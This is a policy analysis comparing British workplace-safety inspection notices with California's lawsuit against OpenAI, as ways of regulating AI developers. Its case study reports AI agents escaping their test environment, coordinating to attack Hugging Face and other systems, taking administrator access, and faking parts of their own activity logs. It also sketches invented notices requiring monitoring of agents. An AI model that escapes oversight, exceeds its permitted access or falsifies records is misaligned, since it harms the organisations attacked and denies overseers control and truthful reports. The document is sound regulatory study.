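Legislators tried to require such a programme by law. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) describes a bill that would have required the state's Department of Justice to designate an AI team, build its expertise, and report to the legislature every year from 2027. Two committees had approved the bill with no votes against. The California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney, Jerry), Artificial Intelligence Program* lists the bill, which began as a measure on clean-car funding, as dead. Unless another statute requires the programme, a later attorney general could close it.

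Enforcers need technical staff well before a trial. The Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025) argued that enforcers must understand how AI systems work to know what evidence to collect or how to prove a violation. Its examples were biased decisions in healthcare, employment and lending, but the point also applies to investigative subpoenas, because a lawyer who does not know that a developer records every command its AI agents issue may never ask for those records.

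An attorney general can hire a university researcher or a consultant for a particular case. This is a sensible way to get deep knowledge of one question, but these experts usually arrive after the office already suspects something, and they take much of what they learned with them when the case ends. Few people know both the technology and the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, reports that one of its writers later moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another moved to the AI developer Anthropic, and one of its advisers moved to OpenAI.

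California's legislature has also passed bills that would create a registry of AI auditors and lay the groundwork for voluntary third-party review, according to the California State Senate's *In The News*. A registry could help the attorney general find experts, though auditors who depend on developers for business might hesitate to testify against them.

### Evaluators without enforcement powers

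Britain and the United States already employ public officials who test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, and its researchers test models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the Commerce Department. In 2024 the two bodies, then both called AI safety institutes, jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

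Neither institute is a safety inspectorate. They depend largely on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models, and they cannot order a company to fix a safeguard or fine it for a weak one. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw can tell the developer and, if their agreement permits, publish the result.

The institutes are good evidence that a government can recruit capable evaluators, but weaker evidence of how an inspectorate would perform, because developers may show more to testers who cannot punish them. If the institutes gained enforcement powers, they could insist on access, but developers might volunteer less. A legislature could instead keep testing and enforcement separate and let the enforcer request an evaluation. California would then rely on a federal body at a time when, as Reuters notes, industry and some Republican lawmakers want the state to defer to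 federal authorities on AI.

### Where good practice is unsettled

Inspectors of AI developers would have few settled standards to rely on. They could recognise a careless test, such as one where nobody trained in biology assessed how much a model could help with biological weapons. But after a careful test, they would have little basis for saying how much risk remained, and the developer's own researchers would know the model better. The claim that an inspectorate would judge better is therefore doubtful at first.

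An inspectorate becomes a more plausible judge of precautions over time. Inspectors who visited every large developer would see which safeguards had failed and where, and the inspectorate could use that knowledge to write guidance that establishes recognised good practice. It could also require a safety case, in which the developer argues that its precautions are adequate. Finding a flaw in that argument takes less knowledge than designing the safeguards, and the developer would have to do most of the explaining. These benefits depend on hiring evaluators from a small field in which the developers are major employers, which puts the inspectorate's independence at risk.

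Defenders of enforcement through the courts can reply that a judge does not need to know what good practice is if the developer has published its own standards. SB 53 takes this approach, and Ziosi points out that developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A developer's promise would also be useful evidence under a reasonable-care law, because it shows what the developer considered feasible and worthwhile. But a judge cannot rely on published promises if no developer has promised the precaution that was needed.

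Courts can sometimes fill that gap. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices. The judges could see for themselves that a radio was cheap and would have brought the warning. If the missing precaution were a method for detecting deception in an AI model, however, a judge would depend much more on experts, and might not hear from them until long after the developer had released the model.

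## Improvement and prohibition notices

Under sections 21 to 24 of the 1974 Act, an HSE inspector who decides that a precaution is inadequate can sign an order and serve it on the company without going to court first. The company must then obey or appeal. The Act does not require a manager to countersign the order.

### The improvement notice

Section 21 allows an inspector to serve an improvement notice on someone who the inspector believes is breaking health and safety law, or has broken it in circumstances that make a repeat likely. In the notice, the inspector must state that opinion, name the legal provision, give reasons and set a deadline for fixing the breach. The deadline cannot fall before the end of the appeal period, which HSE's *Types of notice* gives as 21 days from service.

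HSE advises inspectors to discuss a notice with the company before issuing it, including how long the company needs to obtain new equipment. Inspectors can later extend the deadline, or withdraw the notice before it expires. They must get the company's name right, because a notice addressed to the wrong legal entity is void.

HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*, a drafting guide for inspectors, allows only one requirement per notice. An inspector who wants a machine guarded, and also wants a system to ensure that workers use the guard, must serve two notices. The company must be able to finish the task by the deadline, so an inspector cannot order it to keep a guard in good condition indefinitely, but can order it to set up a maintenance system by a given date. Inspectors normally attach a schedule of measures, which must not go beyond what the law requires and should let the company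 choose "any other equally effective measures".

### The prohibition notice

To issue a prohibition notice under section 22, the inspector must believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The company need not have broken any law, and it need not have started the activity if it is likely to do so. Parliament has repealed an earlier requirement that the risk be "imminent".

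The inspector must specify what creates the risk, and the company may not carry on the activity until it has dealt with the cause. The ban can start immediately or after a stated period. HSE delays the ban only when stopping at once would be more dangerous than carrying on, such as in the middle of a chemical process.

Inspectors can serve both types of notice for the same problem. A prohibition notice might stop work on a defective scaffold, while an improvement notice deals with the poor maintenance that caused the defect. Employees or their representatives should receive a copy, according to HSE's *Service of notices*. HSE also publishes notices in an online register.

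### Appeals

A company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. Under section 24 (*Appeal against improvement or prohibition notice*), the tribunal can cancel the notice, affirm it, or affirm it with changes. Specialist assessors can sit with the tribunal. HSE has to show that the inspector served the notice properly. As in a prosecution, the company has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable.

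An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice until the case ends. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the company asks the tribunal to suspend it and the tribunal agrees. The difference makes sense given the danger involved. A breach that an inspector was willing to leave for three weeks can usually wait for a tribunal too, and a company that had to install expensive equipment before the hearing would gain little from winning. But if an appeal automatically suspended a prohibition notice, a company could restart potentially lethal work just by filing one.

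### From advice to prosecution

Breckland Council's *Enforcing Health & Safety Law* places notices between advice and prosecution on its scale of responses. A company can lawfully ignore an inspector's advice if it meets its duties in another way, but ignoring a notice is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt. HSE can also prosecute the original breach, and it publishes its procedure for choosing between these responses.

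HSE inspectors issue notices but no longer decide whether to prosecute. HSE gave that decision to its in-house lawyers in 2022 to separate it from the investigation, according to *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), a review by HMCPSI, the inspectorate for public prosecutors. The decision to charge a company therefore gets an independent check, but an urgent order to stop work does not.

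The Crown Court can punish a breach of a notice with an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison, according to Local Government Lawyer. Directors are personally liable if they consented to the breach or caused it by neglect. In January 2026 a court fined a London building firm £7,200 and its director £10,800 for offences that included breaching prohibition notices (HSE's *Director and company fined after failing to comply with enforcement notices* (2026)). In August another court fined a sawmill £20,000 for ignoring improvement notices and for other failings, fined its managing director £5,000, and disqualified him from being a company director for five years (HSE's *Cornwall sawmill and company director fined after failing to act*).

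### How many notices, and how fast

HSE (2026) counted 14,927 proactive inspections in the year to March 2026, a provisional figure that excludes its major hazards programme. At its annual meeting in July, it reported 250 prosecutions over 12 months, £34.5 million in fines and an 88% conviction rate, down from 96% the year before, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). HSE reported about 4,400 notices for 2024/25, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft compares with about 7,000 a year earlier. The fall could reflect safer workplaces or less active inspectors.

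An inspector who finds a serious danger can serve a prohibition notice during the visit. The breach may already have lasted for years, so the time from breach to notice depends mainly on when an inspector arrives or somebody reports the problem.

Convictions take much longer. HSE's *Stage 2* sets a target of 12 months for investigating and deciding whether to prosecute. In 2025/26 HSE finished 95% of its non-fatal investigations within 12 months of the incident. For deaths, it finished 83% within 12 months of taking over the lead, usually from the police. Court proceedings add to this time, although about 95% of HSE's prosecutions end in guilty pleas. *Half a century of safety enforcement*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, reviewed a batch of cases that had taken between 20 months and more than five years to reach court. For construction deaths reported between 2006/07 and 2014/15, the official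 average time from incident to conviction was 1,208 days, or about three years and four months (UKPOL's *Stephen Hepburn* (2016)).

### Samson Containers

The case of Samson Containers, which makes skips and metal containers in Lancashire, shows what happens when a company does not cooperate. On 29 August 2024, HSE inspectors visited its site and found welders working without equipment to extract the fumes, which can cause lung cancer. The company had also not assessed the risk from noise. HSE's *Skip manufacturer fined £30,000 after failing to protect workers from carcinogenic fumes* records that the inspectors served several improvement notices, the first in September.

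The inspectors returned several times and found that Samson had done nothing to comply with the notices on welding fumes and on hearing tests for workers exposed to loud noise. HSE dates these two notices to September 2024 and February 2025. On 16 June 2026, Warrington Magistrates' Court convicted Samson of failing to comply with both, fined it £30,000 and ordered it to pay £4,571 in costs and a £2,000 surcharge.

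The first notice came within about a month of the visit, but the conviction took almost 22 months. HSE's account mentions no prohibition notice, although its guidance says that cumulative damage to health can justify an immediate one. An improvement notice works quickly only if the company obeys it. Otherwise, the inspector has to prohibit the work or wait for a court.

### Two illustrative notices to an AI developer

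The notices below are invented. They are written as if a law required AI developers to protect the public from serious harm so far as is reasonably practicable, and gave inspectors powers like HSE's.

> **Illustration 1: improvement notice**
>
> To Example AI Ltd, developer of the model E5. Served on 2 March.
>
> I am of the opinion that you are contravening section 1 of the Act, the duty to protect the public.
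>
> On 24 February I examined the records of 20 training runs in which AI agents could write and run code on machines connected to the internet. In 14 of those runs, neither a person nor a program checked what the agents did. Your own risk assessment names this check as your main safeguard against attacks on outside systems.
>
> By 13 April you must have a working system for monitoring such runs at every data centre you use.
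>
> *Schedule.* The system must record every command the agents issue, in a log they cannot alter. It must alert staff on duty when an agent tries to leave the test environment. You must stage such an attempt to show that the alert works. You may instead take any other equally effective measures.
>
> Signed: A. Inspector

> **Illustration 2: prohibition notice**
>
> To Example AI Ltd, developer of the model E5. Served on 2 March.
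>
> I am of the opinion that training run 17 involves a risk of serious harm to the public.
>
> Agents in this run have twice broken into other companies' computers. You have not found the route they used, and nobody is monitoring them. In my opinion this also contravenes section 1 of the Act, because you could monitor the agents with tools you already own.
>
> You must not continue this run, or start another with the same model and network access, until you have closed the route and begun monitoring. This notice takes effect immediately.
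>
> Signed: A. Inspector

The first notice requires a working system by a set date, which follows HSE's rule against open-ended requirements. It covers every data centre because a developer can move a training run from one to another. HSE's notices for travelling fairground rides similarly apply "at any site in Great Britain".

HSE also warns that an improvement notice may be useless for short-lived work such as construction, because the job may finish before the deadline or during an appeal. A training run can end within weeks, so an order to fix one run might become moot when that run ends. An order to fix the monitoring system would still matter for the next run, though the developer could delay the order by appealing.

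The second notice can take effect at once because a developer can usually save a partly trained model and resume later. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on would be more like stopping a chemical process halfway, so an inspector might have to allow time for a safe switch to an alternative.

### Where "serious personal injury" does not fit

The prohibition notice above refers to "serious harm" because the British test would probably not cover the invented case. Breaking into a company's computers can expose private data or destroy years of work without injuring anyone. An inspector could use section 22 if the agents had reached a hospital's equipment or a power station's controls, but might not know this until after the damage was done. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have raised the same difficulty. The general duty in section 3 would not apply either, since it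 covers only risks to health and safety.

Loss of control is even harder to fit into the test. An AI agent that copies itself to an outside server hasn't injured anyone yet, and experts disagree about how likely it is to injure someone later. Section 22 also covers only activities carried on "by or under the control of" the person who receives the notice, so a developer can obey an order to stop training while the escaped copy keeps running elsewhere.

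British law on major hazards offers a better model. At sites such as large chemical works, a separate kind of prohibition notice applies, and the authority must prohibit the operation if inspectors find a serious deficiency in the overall measures for preventing major accidents or limiting their consequences. Inspectors have to judge the safeguards as a whole, so a fault in one measure may not be enough.

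A statute for AI could combine the two tests:

> An inspector may serve a prohibition notice if the inspector believes that an activity involves, or is likely to involve, a material risk of (a) death or serious injury, (b) serious damage to property, essential services or computer systems, or (c) a model operating outside its developer's effective control; or believes that the developer's measures against any of these risks are seriously deficient.

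The inspectorate would also need the power to order emergency action, such as cancelling an agent's passwords, shutting down rented servers and warning the owners of systems under attack. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would set too high a threshold for urgent orders. But a broader test of "material" risk would give inspectors a great deal of discretion, because almost any advanced model might carry some risk of loss of control.

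### Objections to inspectors' orders

Developers could object that one official should not be able to halt work as expensive as a training run. In an invented but plausible case, a run uses 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, so a pause costs $4.8 million a day unless the developer finds other work for the chips. Falling behind a competitor might cost more. An attorney general seeking an injunction has to persuade a judge before the work stops.

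In Britain, a company can ask a tribunal to suspend a prohibition notice. This protects a developer only if the tribunal can hear the request within days and understand the evidence. A statute could set a deadline for the hearing and require the tribunal to use technical assessors.

A related complaint is that inspectors act before hearing the company's side. Mondaq's *You receive a health and safety improvement or prohibition notice*, a guide for recipients, says some notices will inevitably rest on imperfect information. Inspectors may not have spoken to key staff, and the company has seldom had time to take legal advice.

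An inspector prohibited work by Rotary Yorkshire because the company could not prove that day that some electrical conductors were dead. A test the next day showed that they were. According to the trade magazine SHP, a judge accepted that an entry in HSE's public database could harm a company commercially. The judge suggested that the inspector could instead have ordered the company to leave the area undisturbed until the test. According to WorkNest's *Appealing against an enforcement notice*, the case went on to the Court of Appeal. In the Chevron appeal, the Supreme Court declined to follow that court's 2015 ruling. The judge's suggestion would suit AI well. An inspector could pause a run for two days to read the logs, and prohibit it only if the logs confirmed the danger.

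Orders can also be too vague, a problem the British rules handle fairly well where good practice exists. The recipient must be able to tell what it did wrong and how to put it right. In *Chilcott v Thermal Transfer*, a court refused to uphold a notice that faulted a company for having no written plan of work. The company had a plan, and the problem was that nobody ensured workers followed it. An AI inspector could describe a failing just as precisely, but would find it harder to specify the remedy. The schedule in the first illustration rests on the inspector's own view of good monitoring, because no accepted standard defines it yet.

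Companies have little prospect of compensation for a mistaken notice. A tribunal may order HSE to pay an appellant's legal costs, but these do not include lost business. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an HSE inspector owed no duty of care to a bungee-jumping operator whose business suffered after the inspector's advice led councils to serve notices. A law on AI could compensate developers when an inspector acted unreasonably. Compensating them for every cancelled notice would be riskier, because inspectors might hesitate when the evidence is incomplete and the danger is greatest.

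## California's lawsuit against OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California had no inspector who could serve a notice on the company, and Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation instead. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. No judge has ruled on any of the claims, so the state's account of what OpenAI did is still an allegation.

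### From the attack to the complaint

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

Other states acted before California. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the joint demand for information on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. Bonta served his subpoena 37 days after Alabama's announcement.

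| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face | 0 |
| 3 August | Iowa's coalition demands information | 13 |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing on the attack | 20 |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 34 |
| Early September | Bonta announces a formal investigation | about 45 |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena | 71 |
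| 16 November | Bonta sues | 118 |

OpenAI has replied to the suit in public but, as far as news reports show, not yet in court. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response is not due before mid-December.

### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that hundreds of agents coordinated it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 joined the attack.

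OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure how well they could hack. That decision is defensible, since a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. The dispute is about the safeguards OpenAI used instead. The state alleges that the company assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

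The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The complaint's count of more than 80 losses of control does not show how serious each one was. KQED describes an incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That incident is a loss of control, but it is much less harmful than a two-day attack on another company.

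Outside researchers have examined only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a report on the attack in late August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated, and the state's case depends heavily on both questions.

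OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some factual support. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes recent incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta. These incidents could help either side in court. If every large developer sometimes loses control of its agents, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's precautions unusually poor, but the attack was also easier to foresee.

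### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

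- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, or damage near $1 billion, so deception is the only kind of event left that could apply. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state would still have had to show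 that the deception revealed a greater catastrophic risk, which is a technical judgment.

Other laws define reportable incidents differently. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, though future ones may not be. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered it. Under that bill, developers would have had 72 hours to report to the attorney general any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

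SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not an incident meets the reporting threshold. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public, which sounds close to violating both duties. Yet the complaint's title page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance, and the opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53 either. The California Attorney General's office names a specialised law when it relies on one. Its *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025), against the streaming service Sling TV, cites the state's consumer privacy act as well as the Unfair Competition Law.

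The most likely reason for the choice is that SB 53's enforcement clause allows only penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. A claim under SB 53 would also have led to arguments about whether OpenAI's statements concerned "catastrophic risk" and whether it made them in good faith. A lawyer who has received mostly redacted documents may also be unable to show which promise in a framework the company broke.

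### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law protects consumers as well as competitors. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. The attorney general can sue under it on behalf of the people of California, and did so with several district attorneys in a case about magazine subscriptions.

A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case by proving that OpenAI violated it. "Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in criminal law. The state must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that the company intended to deceive them or that anyone lost money. California's courts have not settled on one test for "unfair". Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, and others ask whether it goes against a policy already expressed in law.

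Deception is probably the easiest of these claims to prove, because it depends mostly on comparing OpenAI's statements with its records. Unlike a deception claim, an unfairness claim would depend partly on whether a missing safeguard was worth its cost, and OpenAI could also argue that testing dangerous abilities makes its models safer for everyone else.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition that harms health, obstructs the use of property or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life, and affects a considerable number of people at once. A factory that fills a neighbourhood with fumes is a typical case. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant caused or helped to create the condition and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. Section 3494 allows a public officer to have the nuisance abated, meaning ended or cleaned up.

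California's courts have extended this old doctrine to a hazard spread across many private homes. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies liable because their businesses had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it endangered children. That knowledge was important to the ruling, which helps explain why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

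OpenAI will probably argue that its agents attacked particular organisations, not the public. Bonta counters that any product or service connected to the internet could be at risk next time. But a judge asked to stop future harm will want evidence that it is likely, not just possible, so the later attacks the state alleges would count for more than general warnings about AI.

OpenAI might also point to the Oklahoma Supreme Court, which in 2021 overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. That court refused to extend nuisance law to the making, marketing and selling of lawful products. The comparison is limited because the agents in July ran on experimental models in OpenAI's own systems, before anyone had bought them, which makes the state's case more like one over the factory's fumes. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, a product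 already on sale, also raised product liability and negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Penalties and court orders

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law cannot exceed $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the most that each defendant could owe would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

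The same number of SB 53 violations, each at that law's maximum, would cost

80 × $1,000,000 = $80,000,000

Neither sum is a forecast, because a loss of control is not automatically a violation of either law, and courts can count violations in other ways. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found 275,195 violations, largely by counting misleading communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total from about $344 million to $302 million in 2022. If a judge counted every misleading safety statement that reached a Californian customer, OpenAI could owe far more than $200,000.

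But a company can pay a penalty and continue testing as before. Boone reports that Bonta is also asking for an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to change its practices, and for the company to give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. An injunction could require a test environment without internet access, staff on duty whenever agents are running, or regular checks by an outside auditor. It could also forbid tests of the most capable models until such safeguards are in place. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. The judge can also punish the company for contempt.

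Abatement would deal with dangers that already exist. A judge might order OpenAI to close the routes its agents used, or to pay for affected organisations to check their systems. In the lead paint case, the companies had to pay into a fund for inspecting homes and removing hazards.

A judge has to write such orders precisely enough for OpenAI to know what would violate them. An order to "monitor your agents adequately" would be too vague. The judge would need the same technical knowledge as an inspector drafting a notice.

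### The steps still to come

OpenAI can answer the complaint point by point, or file a demurrer, which argues that the state would have no case even if every allegation were true. A demurrer would test the nuisance claim before either side pays for a trial. If the judge found a fixable defect, the state could normally amend its complaint.

The state can ask at any stage for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the case ends. Neither Boone's report nor Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions such a request. The judge would consider how likely the state is to win and how much harm each side would suffer from waiting. Since 1983, California's courts have presumed that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's when a law specifically authorises an injunction and the public authority seeking it is reasonably likely to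 win. A defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and a developer would try to show this if it faced a long halt to its training runs.

In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two. The order lasts only until a fuller hearing a few weeks later.

California's case against Uber and Lyft shows that a court can grant a preliminary injunction quickly, but that the injunction may achieve little. The state and three cities sued on 5 May 2020, arguing that the companies had misclassified their drivers as contractors. A judge granted the injunction 97 days later, on 10 August. An appeals court suspended it that month, then upheld it in October. In November, before the order had taken effect, voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies.

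In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires someone to do something new, just as an appeal suspends an HSE improvement notice. An injunction that forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal, like an HSE prohibition notice. If Bonta wanted quick results, he would do better to ask the judge to forbid unmonitored tests than to ask for an order requiring OpenAI to build a monitoring system.

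The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. The dispute over what OpenAI gave the state in response to the state's subpoena is likely to continue here, but the company will risk more because the judge can penalize a party that disobeys discovery orders. The judge can make that party pay the other side's costs, treat disputed facts as proved against it or, in an extreme case, rule against it without a trial. The state could also ask for what METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep trade secrets and security details out of the public record.

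If the case reaches trial, a judge will probably decide it without a jury. The parties can settle before then, as often happens in large state suits against technology companies.

### How long such suits take

California's courts aim to finish ordinary civil cases within two years. Three completed state suits against Google and Meta, all over privacy, took longer.

| Suit | Filed | Settlement announced | Duration | Amount |
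|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona against Google, location tracking | May 2020 | October 2022 | 2 years 4 months | $85 million |
| Texas against Meta, facial recognition | February 2022 | July 2024 | 2 years 5 months | $1.4 billion |
| Texas against Google, location tracking | January 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years 3 months | $1.375 billion, which also settled other privacy claims |

These are prominent cases with large sums at stake, and they may have taken longer than most. Some suits end the day they begin because the parties negotiated first. Bonta, for example, filed his complaint against Sling TV and announced a settlement on the same day. Others last far longer, such as the lead paint case, which local governments in California began in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million.

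Bonta filed his complaint 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. That was fast, given that Arizona investigated Google for about 21 months before suing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a much longer earlier inquiry, in which his office spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating over OpenAI's plan to restructure. That inquiry ended in October 2025 with concessions that included a commitment to prioritise safety.

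If the suit against OpenAI lasts as long as the three in the table, it will end between March 2029 and February 2030. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

### Whether a notice would have been faster

An inspector with HSE's powers and a statute covering damage to computer systems could have served a prohibition notice within a day or two of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. More than four months later, California has no order against OpenAI. If Bonta obtained a preliminary injunction as quickly after filing as the state did against Uber and Lyft, it would come on 21 February 2027, 215 days after the disclosure.

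Part of that gap came from the attorney general's choices. Bonta could have asked for a temporary restraining order in July, before finishing his investigation, using OpenAI's own published account as evidence. But his lawyers knew little then about how the company ran its tests, and would have struggled to tell a judge exactly what to forbid. An inspector could have entered the company, read the logs and written a narrower order.

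Unlike a judgment, a notice cannot penalise OpenAI for what has already happened or make it give up profits. A company that defies a notice may also not be convicted for a long time, as in the Samson Containers case. The inspector's advantage in speed is greatest when the danger is continuing and the company obeys.

Publicity can change a company's behaviour before a court rules. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. It is hard to know how much of this Bonta caused. OpenAI had begun publishing accounts of the attack before he announced a formal investigation, and it was also under pressure from customers, Congress and other states. The same doubt applies to Texas's lawsuit against Meta, because Facebook had announced three months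 before Texas sued that it would shut down its facial recognition system.

A company also faces publicity before it can defend itself in court. Six days after filing, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). HSE's public register of notices can similarly harm a company's reputation, but within weeks of receiving a notice the company can ask a tribunal to cancel it. OpenAI may wait years for a judge to decide whether Bonta's accusation is true, and meanwhile it can choose for itself which safeguards to improve.

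## Consistency between similar cases

OpenAI's complaint that California sued it alone raises the question of whether two developers that run the same risk get the same response from the state. Unlike attorneys general, HSE has a published procedure for keeping its responses consistent, the Enforcement Management Model (EMM), whose principles its inspectors apply to every enforcement decision.

HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) sets a fairly modest aim. It defines consistency as taking a similar approach in similar circumstances, and adds that this "does not mean uniformity".

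### The steps of the model

The 2014 version of HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* has seven steps. HSE's website listed a "Version 1" in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

The inspector first chooses which hazards to deal with, then looks for immediate danger. If something could cause serious personal injury, the inspector prohibits the activity or seizes the dangerous object before doing anything else. The remaining steps help the inspector decide what else the company must fix and whether it deserves punishment.

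The inspector next compares the actual risk found on site with the benchmark risk, which is the risk that would remain if the company did everything the law required. Inspectors describe both in words, because they seldom have numbers. They rate the consequence as serious (death, permanent disability or immediate hospital treatment), significant (more than three days off normal work) or minor, and the likelihood as probable, possible, remote or negligible. They use one table for accidents that would hurt one person or a few, and another for those that would hurt many. They judge the harm that could have happened, even if nobody was hurt.

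The difference between the two risks is the "risk gap", which can be extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. HSE's *Enforcement guidance framework* gives the example of a badly guarded machine that will probably take off a worker's arm. With a proper guard, the worst likely outcome is a bumped knee.

The inspector then considers how authoritative the broken standard is. A "defined" standard appears in an Act, a regulation or an Approved Code of Practice. An "established" standard is a published or commonly known one, such as a European technical standard for a type of machine. An "interpretative" standard is one that the inspector or an HSE specialist works out from first principles, or that HSE has not generally published. HSE expects firmer action against a company that ignored a well-known rule than against one that had little published guidance to follow.

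The risk gap and the standard together give the "initial enforcement expectation":

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice, and consider prosecution | Improvement notice, and consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
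| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

HSE has a separate table for duties that do not control risk directly, such as reporting accidents. Another table covers activities that need HSE's permission. The inspector uses it to measure how far the company has departed from the document HSE approved, and the company can lose its permission if the departure is serious.

The inspector can then adjust the response, usually by one level, based on factors specific to the company. These are its past accidents, earlier warnings, inspection history and general conditions, whether anyone suffered serious harm, and whether the company broke the law to save money. For lesser breaches, the inspector also considers how much confidence they have in the management.

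The inspector then considers strategic factors, including the public interest, the protection of vulnerable people, the effect on other companies, and whether the improvement will last. The inspector may also consider job losses if strict enforcement over a small risk gap would close a workplace. Finally, the inspector checks that the action deals with the underlying cause. If the planned action differs from the one the model indicates, the inspector discusses it with a line manager and records the reasons.

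### An unguarded lathe

HSE illustrates the model with an unguarded metal bar spinning in a lathe. The bar could entangle and kill the operator, but HSE rates the actual risk as a probable serious injury. Only one person is likely to be hurt, so the inspector uses the table for low casualties. A regulation requires employers to prevent access to rotating bars, so the standard is defined. An effective guard would eliminate the likelihood of serious injury, so the risk gap is extreme.

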